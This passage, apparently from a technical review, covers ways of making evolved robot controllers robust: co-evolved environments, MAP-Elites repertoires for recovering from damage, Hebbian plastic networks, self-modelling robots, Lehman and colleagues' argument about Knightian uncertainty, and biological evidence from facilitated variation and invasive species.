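A process that rewards difficulty may produce challenges that are solvable but useless. For example, two levels might each have a pair of identical doors, with the prize behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other, and nothing to tell the agent which level it is in. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for each level separately, and that policy scores 1. An agent that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and any agent will have a regret of at least 0.5 on one of the two levels. A teacher that maximises regret could therefore return to these levels forever, even with perfect estimates. Selecting levels by learnability does not help, because learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, as it does here by guessing. Drawing half the training levels at random, as Rutherford and colleagues do, at least limits the time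 the agent can waste on such levels.

Regret also does not reflect how often a situation will arise in deployment, so, like overly wide random ranges, it can make an agent needlessly cautious. Sygkounas and colleagues hope that a language model's general knowledge will lead to more relevant environments, but they did not measure relevance. Their driving environments look plausible, with badly parked cars and drivers who brake without warning. The long chains of keys and doors in their mazes are harder to justify.

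### Challenges the generator cannot produce

POET's courses can contain only gaps, stumps and rough ground, so it will never make a patch of ice or break the walker's leg, however long it runs. Wang and colleagues accept that progress lasts only as long as the space of environments and the available computing power allow. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aims to invent new challenges without limit.

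Environments written as program code could in principle contain almost anything, but the researchers behind COvolve narrowed the possibilities again. Their instructions limit each maze to six doors, forbid keys in the obstacle arena and keep the car on one loop of road. The generator also has to use hand-written functions that check whether a solution exists. COvolve needs these checks because it selects the environments where the agents do worst, so without them it would select impossible ones. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest regret as a possible replacement, but that would bring back the problem of estimating regret.

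A new course or maze also uses the same simulator's physics, including any errors in it. The agents in all these experiments stayed in software, so the results do not show whether co-evolution narrows the reality gap. This question does not arise for Core War, because its warriors are meant to run on the simulated computer.

The score is usually fixed as well, and changing the environments does not correct a flawed score. Wang and colleagues wrote that the reward would eventually have to change too. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. The researchers call the work preliminary and say that longer searches are needed to show how far the approach can go. An evolving evaluator could also drift towards rewarding the wrong things, so someone would still have to check it against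 a fixed standard.

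## The view that agents must adapt after deployment

Co-evolution does not correct errors in the simulator's physics. Researchers who favour adaptation expect all advance preparation to leave such gaps, because only the real world can provide complete information about itself. But real trials are slow and can break a robot, so it may be possible to run only ten of them, compared with millions in a simulator. On this view, evolution should prepare an agent to make good use of a few real trials, or of the sensor readings it gets anyway while it works.

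### Real trials during evolution

A robot can supply some of this information before its controller is finished. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) starts from the idea that high fitness in simulation often conflicts with good transfer. The simulator is left unchanged, and the search is used to learn which controllers it simulates inaccurately.

Each controller c has a disparity d(c), which measures how differently the robot behaves in simulation and in reality. For a walking robot, d(c) could be the difference between the distances it covers in each, which is the size of the transfer loss. Measuring d(c) requires a trial on the real robot, so the algorithm measures it for a few controllers and estimates it for the rest.

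1. The algorithm evolves controllers in simulation and occasionally runs one on the real robot.
2. It measures that controller's disparity.
3. It fits a model that predicts disparity from the way a controller behaves in simulation.
4. It gives every candidate two scores, its simulated fitness and its predicted disparity.
5. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores, and returns to step 1.

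If two bouncing gaits each lose more than 800 millimetres on the real floor in the first trials, while three low, slow gaits lose less than 100, the model will predict a large disparity for another bouncing gait. The algorithm can then rate that gait lower without a trial.

The four-legged robot's controller A walked 1,294 millimetres in simulation with a disparity of 883, and a hypothetical controller B walked 950 with a disparity of 30. Neither beats the other on both scores, so both survive. A third controller that walked 900 millimetres with a disparity of 200 would lose to B on both and drop out. Rank inversion is harmful because a search that selected only for fitness would have kept A and might have lost B.

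Koos and colleagues tested the approach on navigation with an e-puck and on walking with a four-legged, eight-motor robot. In both cases, it needed only about ten physical experiments to find efficient controllers that transferred well. Ten walks of ten seconds each take less than two minutes, while a full evolutionary run on the real robot takes 22 hours.

The method has drawbacks. A robot that stands still has no disparity, so it also survives step 5, and someone has to decide how much fitness to give up for better transfer. The search also penalizes any gait that the simulator models badly, even one that would do far better on the real floor than in simulation. The controller is fixed once evolution ends, and the ten trials covered one intact robot on one floor, so they are little help if a leg breaks a month later.

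### A store of different behaviours

A robot with a broken leg needs another way to walk. MAP-Elites keeps the alternatives, most of which an ordinary evolutionary run discards. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm in general terms. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used it to build a behaviour repertoire for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. The robot's controller has 36 parameters, which set how far, when and for how long each joint swings. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later recounted this robot's recovery from damage.

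1. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features that distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. Cully and colleagues measured the distance walked in five seconds. Their six features were the proportions of time that each leg spent on the ground.
2. The designer divides the range of each feature into levels, which gives a grid of cells. Five levels for each of six legs make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.
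3. The algorithm creates some controllers at random, 400 in this case, simulates them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and copies the controller there with small random changes. Each of the 36 parameters had a 5% chance of changing.
5. It simulates the copy and records its performance and features.
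6. If the cell that matches those features is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it performs better.
7. The algorithm returns to step 4. Cully and colleagues stopped it after 40 million simulations.

A controller competes only with others in the same cell. A slow gait that hardly uses the middle left leg would soon disappear from an ordinary population, but here it survives as long as no similar gait is faster. The robot needs this kind of gait if its middle left leg snaps off.

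A changed copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, and may be the best controller yet found for that cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than a separate search for each cell did. They called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments. They warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no controller can produce the cell's behaviour or because the search failed to find one. For the six-legged robot, the search filled about 13,000 of the 15,625 cells.

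Filling them took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and the gaits add up to more than six years of simulated walking. Mouret and a co-author (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. They argue that the best controllers in different cells tend to have much in common, and propose a version that uses what they share to get similar or better results with fewer evaluations. The designers do this work only once per type of robot, before deployment.

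### Choosing a gait after damage

The damaged robot can't try all 13,000 gaits, and the speeds stored with them come from a simulation of an intact body. Cully and colleagues treat those speeds as first guesses and correct them after each trial. They assume that the guesses for gaits with similar features will be wrong by similar amounts.

Let s(x) be the stored speed of gait x, m the list of speeds measured so far and s the stored speeds of the same gaits. The corrected prediction is

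μ(x) = s(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − s).

Here k lists the correlations between x and each tested gait, and K contains the correlations among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Statisticians call this kind of model a Gaussian process. The correlations fall from 1 towards 0 as gaits become less alike. After a single trial of gait y, and ignoring the noise, the formula reduces to

μ(x) = s(x) + k(x, y) · (m(y) − s(y)).

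Each gait's predicted speed changes by the error on the tested gait multiplied by the correlation between the two gaits. Suppose the damaged robot tries the most promising stored gait, which has a predicted speed of 0.30 metres per second, and reaches only 0.10. The error is −0.20.

| Gait | Stored speed (m/s) | Correlation with the tested gait | Prediction after the trial (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
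| Tested gait | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Similar gait | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.29 − 0.18 = 0.11 |
| Different gait | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 |

The similar gait was ranked second in the store, but the robot now skips it and tries the different one, because one bad trial lowered the predictions for a family of similar gaits.

The algorithm also adds a small bonus for uncertainty, so that it sometimes tries gaits unlike those it has already tested. With Cully and colleagues' settings, the bonus would be about 0.05 for the different gait and 0.02 for the similar one, so their order stays the same. The search ends when a measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait. If the different gait's measured speed were 0.22 and no prediction exceeded 0.24, the robot would stop there.

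In simulated tests, Cully and colleagues found that the search worked well when they set each trial to strongly affect the predictions for about 10% of the gaits. A wider influence made recovery quicker but risked missing good gaits, while a much narrower one meant the search rarely finished within 20 trials.

They tested the method on the real robot in six conditions. In each, they ran the recovery five times with each of eight separately evolved repertoires, for a total of 240 runs across the six conditions. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always stands on three legs while it swings the other three.

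| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. It took between 3 and 16 trials in 90% of runs. The robot reached its limit of 20 trials in only 2 of the 240 runs.

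The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it wasn't designed for a damaged robot, and Cully and colleagues say they included it only for reference. Their simulated damage tests are more informative because they show that the repertoire was essential. The same kind of statistical search found no working gait when it was run directly on all 36 parameters without the repertoire.

Adaptation also helped the undamaged robot cross the reality gap. It needed a median of three trials to find a gait 30% faster than the hand-designed one. The formula uses only the difference between predicted and measured speed, so it corrects for errors in the simulator in the same way as for a missing leg, without identifying the cause.

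### Connections that change while the robot acts

To use a repertoire, the robot has to stop and run trials. Research on plasticity aims to avoid these trials by evolving networks whose connections keep changing as the robot moves. The rules for these changes usually derive from an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, set off the current line of research. Their rule changes the strength w of the connection from neuron i to neuron j at every time step by

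Δw = η(A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the two neurons. Evolution sets the five coefficients η, A, B, C and D separately for every connection. It does not set the strengths, which start at random each time the robot is switched on.

Suppose a connection has η = 0.1, A = 1, B = −0.2 and C = D = 0. If neuron i has activity 0.5 and neuron j has activity 0.8, the change is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.03, so the connection gets stronger. If j's activity drops to 0 while i's stays at 0.5, the change is 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01, so the connection weakens. A damaged leg alters the robot's sensor readings, which alters the activity of the neurons, so the connections change without the robot needing a score or a report that anything is wrong.

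Najarro and Risi credit the idea to Floreano and Urzelai, who around 2000 evolved Hebbian rules for networks with random starting strengths. Those networks had 12 neurons and a choice of four types of rule, and they controlled a simple robot that had to navigate. Najarro and Risi used an evolution strategy to evolve 61,440 coefficients, five for each of the 12,288 connections in their walking network.

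They used a simulated four-legged robot and scored each candidate on the average distance it travelled with two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested the best networks on a third body, with damage to the left front leg. For comparison, they evolved ordinary networks with fixed connections in the same way.

| Body | During evolution | Plastic network, distance | Fixed network, distance |
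|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Seen | 1,051 ± 113 | 1,604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged | Seen | 1,019 ± 116 | 1,431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged | Unseen | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

The fixed network walked about 40 to 50% further than the plastic network on the bodies used in evolution, but it hardly moved on the new one. The plastic network still walked on the new body, though less than half as far as before. These figures are for the best networks from a single evolutionary run. Across runs, the plastic networks' results on the new body varied widely, and Najarro and Risi could not explain why some coped and others didn't. They suspect that reliable results would require evolution on many bodies with random damage, which would again require a varied simulator.

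The plastic network's connections settled from their random start in 30 to 80 time steps. When Najarro and Risi set some of the connections to zero during a walk, the network rebuilt them within a few steps.

### New bodies, damage and terrain

For several years the evidence on walking came only from simulated robots. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two real robots. They added a step that divides the connection strengths in each layer by the largest one, because repeated changes can otherwise make them grow without limit.

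The first robot resembles a dung beetle and has six legs and 18 joints. Leung and colleagues evolved plastic networks, fixed networks and LSTMs to control it, without varying the terrain, masses, joints or friction in the simulator. An LSTM has fixed connections and a small internal memory, and can also adjust its behaviour to what has just happened. In simulation all three types performed about equally well, with the LSTMs slightly ahead. They then tested the top three networks of each type on the real robot. With the fastest plastic network, the robot walked at about 7 centimetres per second, while with the fixed networks and the LSTMs it barely left its starting position in 20 seconds.

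The second robot resembles a gecko and has four legs and 16 joints. A plastic network evolved only on flat ground with an intact body produced these speeds on the real robot.

| Condition | Speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|
| Flat ground | about 12 |
| Uneven wooden blocks | about 6 |
| Left front leg locked | about 5 |
| Right hind leg locked | about 5 |
| Both front legs locked | about 4 |

It is impressive that the gecko-like robot walked at all with half its legs locked, but Leung and colleagues tested no other type of network on it. A fixed network might also have kept it moving.

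The comparison on the beetle-like robot also leaves out an important alternative. Most engineers would vary the simulator while training a fixed network, a method called domain randomisation, but Leung and colleagues did not. Their experiment therefore shows that plasticity helped in the absence of domain randomisation, but not which of the two works better. They want to try them together, and cite a study in which a network with a changeable memory generalised best to new robot bodies when its designers also varied the simulator.

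It isn't clear that the plastic networks did better because they learned. Leung and colleagues suggest that the number of values a network can change while walking matters. The plastic network could change 4,352 values and the LSTM only 120, though each had about 22,000 evolved parameters. The plastic network also seems to have used its connections to produce the rhythm of walking. The connection strengths rose and fell in a steady cycle, which stopped when somebody lifted the robot off the floor and resumed when its feet touched the ground. A controller like this may cope with an unfamiliar body simply because its rhythm responds to contact with the ground.

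Random starting strengths, a form of variation inside the controller, may help too, since evolution then has to find rules that work from many starting points. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM's memory also started at random.

*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares plastic networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The simulated four-legged robot trained with an intact body and with a shortened shin on either front leg. The test bodies had a shortened shin on one of the rear legs. PPO did significantly better on the training bodies, and the plastic networks did better on the new ones.

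Najarro and Risi's fixed and plastic networks differed in the same way. So did the evolved networks and Chocolate in Brussels, where the method that lost less in deployment had little or no advantage in simulation. However, plastic networks are hardly restricted in the Brussels sense, since they have five times as many evolved parameters as fixed networks of the same size. In Najarro and Risi's experiment and in the comparison with PPO, the new condition was also close to an old one, with the same kind of damage on another leg. But the gecko-like robot had not been damaged at all during evolution.

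Designers can also add plasticity after evolution has finished. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) describes a robot whose fixed network evolves in an environment that doesn't change. A Hebbian rule then adjusts the evolved connections when the surroundings change, using the fitness score as feedback. The evolved connections are a better starting point than random ones, but the robot has to be able to measure its own performance, which Najarro and Risi's robot did not need to do.

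### Robots that rebuild a model of themselves

A robot could also correct the simulator instead of the controller. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) described a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body. The robot made a movement and recorded its sensor readings. An algorithm then searched for simulated bodies that would have produced the same readings, and kept several candidates. Next, the algorithm looked for the movement for which the candidates' predicted readings differed most, and the robot carried out that movement.

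Suppose one candidate has a full left leg and another has half a left leg. Raising the right leg might tilt both bodies by the same amount, so the robot couldn't use that movement to choose between them. Pushing down with the left leg might tilt the first by ten degrees and the second by two. If the real robot tilts by three, the candidate with half a leg is probably more accurate.

Once the robot had a good enough model, it used the model as a simulator to search for a gait, then walked with that gait. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

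Cully and colleagues doubt that diagnosis is the best way for a robot to recover. They argue that sensors for monitoring the robot's own condition are expensive and, citing Bongard and colleagues' paper among others, that the diagnosis is often wrong. Their own method needs only the speed of each gait. But a robot with a corrected model can search for behaviours that nobody evolved in advance, which is an advantage over a stored repertoire of gaits. The two approaches can also be combined, since Cully and colleagues note that a model the robot had discovered for itself could be used to fill a repertoire.

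### Whether trials are safe

Repertoires and self-models both require the robot to try out actions, and the transferability approach requires trials before deployment. Any of these trials can damage the robot. Cully and colleagues compared rival search methods in simulation because months of trials would have repeatedly worn out or broken the physical robot.

They can answer that recovery takes about eight trials rather than hundreds, and that the repertoire already excludes some dangerous behaviours. For a robotic arm with eight joints, for instance, they stored only positions in which the simulated arm didn't hit itself. But a safe movement may become dangerous once the body is damaged. A robot that models itself can do most of its searching in simulation, although it still has to make some movements before it can identify the damage.

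Trials can also require someone to return the robot to its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes RTE, a successor to Cully and colleagues' method. RTE also fills its store with MAP-Elites but needs no reset after damage, although falls are still just as harmful.

Plastic networks avoid separate trials because they adapt during normal operation. However, they can't test a change before making it. If the evolved rule responds badly to a new kind of damage, the network has no mechanism for stopping the changes.

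### Whether the robot can measure its own performance

A repertoire is useful only if the robot can tell which gait worked. The six-legged robot estimated its speed with a depth camera and software that maps the surroundings and locates the robot in them. Cully and colleagues compared these estimates with hand measurements of 40 gaits, and the median estimate was 2.2% too low. When the robot flipped over, the software could report a movement of several metres, so they counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. Occasional readings that were far too low did little harm, because the robot chose another gait.

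This works well for walking speed, but many tasks are harder to score. The robotic arm had to drop a ball into a bin, and an external camera tracked its gripper. Such a camera is easy to provide in a factory, but a robot alone in a collapsed building would have to manage without one. A camera on the robot may itself break. Cully and colleagues also left the user to decide how large a drop in performance should start the search.

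Najarro and Risi's networks don't need a score after deployment, which is their main advantage here. But they can adapt to damage only if it affects the sensor readings. If a robot were carrying the wrong parcel, the readings from its legs would be normal, so the mistake would not cause its connections to change.

### Whether the store contains an answer

The robotic arm also shows that recovery is less reliable when the repertoire lacks suitable movements. The arm's repertoire held about 11,200 positions, sorted by where the gripper ended up. Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways and ran the recovery 15 times for each. In 12 of the 14 cases, the gripper always came within five centimetres of the middle of the bin. In the other two, it did so in only 60% and 80% of runs. The movements that would have worked in those two cases were too different from the ones that suit an intact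 arm, and the repertoire didn't contain them.

Cully and colleagues blame the features they chose. The store describes each arrangement of the eight joints only by the position of the gripper, so it keeps just one of the many arrangements that can put the gripper in the same place. More detailed features would have preserved more alternatives, but each additional feature with five levels would have multiplied the number of cells in the store by five.

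The choice of features mattered less for the six-legged robot. In simulation, the method still worked well when Cully and colleagues picked six features at random from a list of 63. This suggests that designers don't have to guess which damage will occur, as long as the store contains enough different ways of doing the task.

The robot can adapt this way only if its task stays the same. Every gait in the store was selected for moving the robot forward on flat ground, so the robot can recover from many injuries but has no stored behaviour for climbing out of a ditch. A self-model could help it invent one if the model included the ditch and somebody had supplied a way to score attempts to get out.

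## The view that no anticipated set of conditions is enough

Even a robot that adapts depends on choices its designers made in advance, such as the features that sort its stored gaits and the score it uses to pick one. Designers also decide which parameters a randomised simulator varies and which obstacles POET can put on its courses. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that no list of conditions drawn up in advance can be complete, because the world keeps producing situations that nobody has thought of. They want machine learning to borrow from biological evolution, which copes with such situations although it cannot foresee them. Two of the five researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier helped develop POET.

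### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can attach probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where nobody can. Dice involve risk, as does a simulator that draws the floor's friction from a known range. Lehman and colleagues borrow an example of uncertainty from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Nobody could have estimated the probability that someone would invent the wheel, because anyone able to describe that event had already invented it.

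Milton Friedman, another economist, rejected the distinction. He thought people could be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the chips that now run AI, because he had no concept of a computer. They think machine learning rests on an assumption like Friedman's, except that the engineer is blamed for leaving a surprise out of the training.

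Some policies cope better with surprises than others, so an agent can be better or worse prepared for events that nobody can describe in advance. An aircraft that carries reserve fuel is at a slight disadvantage on ordinary days to one that carries just enough for its route, but it has more options in almost any emergency. Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty as the capacity to succeed, or at least to fail gracefully, in new situations that nobody could have foreseen.

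In their example of how training can fall short, an agent learns which mushrooms to eat. It knows each mushroom's thickness and cap size. The edible and deadly kinds it meets in training differ on these two measures, so its neural network learns a boundary between them. The agent then finds a species that was not in its training but shares features with the edible ones. A network that generalises in the usual way may classify it as food, whereas a sensible agent would leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone because a mistake could be fatal.

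Suppose a meal is worth 1 point, death costs 1,000, and the network puts the chance that the new mushroom is edible at 99.95%. The expected score for eating it is

0.9995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 1,000 ≈ 0.5,

so an agent that maximises its expected score eats it. The formula is fine, but the 99.95% comes from experience with other mushrooms and may be badly wrong for this one. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Lehman and colleagues welcome such detectors but point out that they leave open what the agent should do next. It can simply walk away from a mushroom, whereas a car that meets something strange on a motorway may be in more danger if it stops.

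### Two strategies for an open world

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach anticipate-and-train. Engineers collect a wide range of problems, add variations they think might arise, train a single policy until it handles them all, and release it into a changing world. Domain randomisation works this way, as does red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a language model misbehave and its developers train it on those inputs.

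The alternative, diversify-and-filter, maintains many different solutions at once. Unforeseen events eliminate some of them, and variants of the survivors take their place. Lehman and colleagues see this process not only in evolution but also in markets, where firms fail, and in science, where experiments refute hypotheses.

They also warn that intensive training on anticipated problems can increase the danger from unanticipated ones, because the agent comes to rely on the designers' assumptions. They compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007. Lenders had assumed that many high-risk borrowers would not default together, and the more they exploited that assumption, the worse the damage was when it proved false.

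They credit the robustness of evolution's products to four conditions that work together.

1. The test is whether a lineage persists, and it has no time limit. Trilobites prospered for more than 200 million years before predators such as early jawed fish helped drive them to extinction.
2. Evolution keeps producing variety. Each way of living amounts to a different bet on what the future will be like.
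3. Organisms create new situations for one another, as when a predator evolves a new way to hunt.
4. Any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns. Mammals, for instance, have fear reactions that save time by relying on simple visual features, and tolerate false alarms because a missed predator is worse.

Lehman and colleagues hypothesize that these conditions explain why organisms are robust, but they do not test this by removing one condition at a time.

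### What reinforcement learning leaves out

The standard theory of reinforcement learning describes an agent in a fixed environment. At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The theory usually assumes that the agent will later work in the same environment it trained in. Real environments change, often because people and other agents react to the new agent.

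The theory also limits how far ahead the agent looks. Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value and one 1,000 steps later for 0.004%. A robot that acts ten times a second would therefore be almost indifferent to an accident two minutes away. A larger γ extends this horizon but makes training slower and noisier. Some algorithms maximise the average reward instead, but their theory often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

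Training is also usually divided into separate episodes. A robot may finish each task slightly faster by straining its motors. If every simulated episode starts with new motors, the wear never builds up, but a real robot that works this way for months will wear out.

Finally, developers often train one policy and then deploy many copies of it. Suppose each of 1,000 identical cars fails on average one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, but if the same rare weather causes them all, every car fails on the same day, on average once in nearly three years. The failure rate per car is the same in both cases, so training that scores one car at a time does not favour either. A varied fleet would be less likely to fail all at once.

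Researchers have developed algorithms that account for variable rewards, worst cases and uncertain dynamics. Lehman and colleagues consider these useful but object that the experimenter must still specify what can vary and how much each outcome matters. They raise the same objection about the learning algorithm. When deep Q-learning, a widely used method, turned out to overestimate rewards, it could not correct itself, so researchers had to notice the flaw and write a corrected version.

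Much of this criticizes common practice rather than what reinforcement learning can do. An engineer can simulate worn motors or a whole fleet, and can make the episodes longer. But someone has to notice each omission before it can be fixed, so the criticism is stronger as a prediction that there will always be another one.

### Why learning to learn may not be enough

Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can master a new one quickly, which is roughly what OpenAI's researchers hoped their controller with a memory would do. Lehman and colleagues argue that this does not answer the objection, because the new tasks normally come from the same distribution as the training tasks. By the end of training, the agent has met every kind of task many times, so it only needs to work out which kind it is facing and apply a solution it already has.

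For example, an agent might train in mazes where the prize is either on the left or the right. The best policy is to check the left and, if the prize isn't there, go right. The agent seems to learn where the prize is in each new maze, but it had no reason to acquire a method for finding a prize behind a locked door. The researchers accept that meta-learning could in theory produce a more general ability, but they doubt that current versions have produced one that can handle many qualitatively new situations over a long deployment.

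However, choosing among known solutions can solve more problems than this example suggests. When the six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues lost a leg, it found a stored gait that still worked. But this approach fails if a new problem needs an ability that none of the known solutions has.

### How evolution can prepare a lineage for new goals

Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart's theory of facilitated variation offers a partial explanation for how lineages adapt to new conditions. It holds that organisms are built so that random mutations often have useful effects. For example, a small change in a growth signal can reshape a limb without separate changes to its bones, muscles, blood vessels and nerves, because they all respond to the signal through existing mechanisms.

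Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used simulations to study how this property might evolve. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, simple components that output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each circuit had four inputs and one output, and its fitness was the fraction of input combinations for which it gave the right answer. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Some populations had this goal throughout. For others the goal changed every 20 generations, for instance by replacing one XOR with EQ, which is true if the inputs are the same. That replacement reverses the correct output for half of the 16 input combinations, but the overall structure of the problem stays the same.

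After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often adapt to a familiar goal within one generation, with one or two mutations. The others took about a dozen times as many generations when their goal changed. The circuits that evolved under changing goals had separate modules for the sub-goals, and a mutation at one of a few key positions could change a module's function.

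Parter and colleagues then set goals that neither group had faced. They also ran contests in mixed populations, with half the genomes from each group. When the goal combined familiar sub-goals in a new way, descendants of the genomes evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of contests. When one sub-goal was unfamiliar but the structure was otherwise familiar, those descendants took over in about 70%. With random goals, the two sides were equally likely to win.

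The researchers repeated the experiment with RNA molecules, which had to fold into a target shape made of loops and stems. Molecules that had evolved under changing targets won about 68% of contests when the new target combined familiar parts, but they had no significant advantage when one part was unfamiliar. The benefit therefore depended on the system, even for unfamiliar goals that shared most of their structure with the old ones.

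Circuits that were ready for change also used more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and put slight pressure on circuits to be small, the circuits lost much of their ability to adapt within a few tens of generations. A long stable period could therefore make a lineage less able to cope with the next change.

### When evolution overfits its past

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, investigated when a lineage generalises from its past. They simulated a network of genes that regulate one another's activity. The network turned an initial pattern of activity into an adult organism, which they pictured as an insect with four features, such as antennae and front wings. The class of targets contained eight insects, but selection favoured only three of them, one after another.

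The researchers gave the evolved network 5,000 random initial patterns and counted the resulting adults to see what it tended to produce. The outcome depended on how often the target had changed during evolution. With a change every two generations, the network produced a compromise that matched none of the three targets. With a change every four million generations, it produced only the first target. With a change every 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and three of the insects it had not been evolved to produce, but it produced the targets more often.

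The researchers also followed a network over time while the target changed every 20,000 generations. It at first became better at producing the whole class, then worse, while its match to the three past targets kept improving. This resembles overdesign, with past environments in place of the simulator. Following standard practice in machine learning, Kouvaris and colleagues added a cost for connections between genes:

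fitness = b − λc, with c = (1/N²) Σ |b_ij|.

Here b measures how closely the adult matches the current target, b_ij is the strength of the connection between two genes, N is the number of traits and λ sets how heavily connections are penalised. The penalty favours networks with few connections. Connections within a feature were useful for every target, while many of those between features only reflected which combinations happened to occur in the three examples. With a suitable λ, evolution kept the useful connections and removed the others, and the network produced all eight insects.

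Penalizing the squares of the connection strengths helped less. A weak connection adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, so there is little pressure to remove it altogether. Adding random noise to the targets helped a little, but only delayed the overfitting. When the penalty on connections was too high, the network learned nothing.

The result supports the Brussels group's emphasis on limiting complexity, and it shows that selection for current fitness can sometimes prepare a lineage for targets it has not encountered. But all eight insects were combinations of the same features, so the experiment never required a new kind of feature. A preference for few connections also suits a problem whose features are independent, and Kouvaris and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards simplicity has to match the problem.

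Both studies also suggest that variety within a population is not always necessary. Parter and colleagues found less genetic variation in the populations that adapted quickly, because their ability to adapt depended on what a mutation could do to each individual. Kouvaris and colleagues represented their whole population by a single genotype and kept each mutation that improved it, with no competition between lineages. The four conditions concern situations much stranger than a new combination of wings and antennae, so these findings don't refute them. However, the findings do mean that the best simulated evidence for evolutionary generalisation comes from a mechanism other than variety within a population, and from new conditions that closely resemble past ones.

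### What invasive species do and do not show

Lehman and colleagues draw their main evidence from nature. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks, then spread rapidly and displaced native species. They had not evolved for the lakes, so their success there looks like robustness far outside the conditions in which they evolved.

Successful invaders are a biased sample, however. Most introduced populations die out within a few generations, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, which gives establishment rates from 10% for invasive weeds to 30% for conservation programmes and for natural enemies introduced to control pests. An older rule of thumb, the tens rule, is that about one in ten introduced species becomes established and about one in ten of those becomes invasive, or one in a hundred overall.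 *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* warns that such calculations are unreliable because most failed introductions leave no record.

The rates also vary a great deal. About half of the vertebrate species that people introduced between Europe and North America became established. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports 61% for organisms released to control weeds, a rate that is higher partly because people released them deliberately in large numbers. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) found that the rate at which established plants become invasive varies widely around the world. A species also counts as a success if only one of its introductions works, so success rates for species can be much higher than those for individual releases.

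Larger founding groups do better even when the species stays the same. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies and found that populations with more founders were more likely to establish themselves. In the experiments for which they had the raw data, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11. If ten animals had a 20% chance, a hundred would have about a 74% chance. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, checked 23 reports of bird populations founded by fewer than 30 individuals and could substantiate only two.

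*Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, an analysis of 832 bird releases, found no benefit from releasing more birds. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) re-analysed the data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. They attributed that result to flawed statistics and found that the number of founders had a strong effect on whether a population became established.

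Not all of these failures count against the robustness of organisms, because a small group can die out through bad luck or inbreeding even in a suitable place. Some species also seem to be good colonists in general. In *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, species that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59% chance of establishing themselves in Taiwan, compared with 23% for the others, though this may be because people had released the successful species more often. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* (Moulton and Cropper, 2014) compared songbird introductions in New Zealand, Australia and the United States and found that location matters too.

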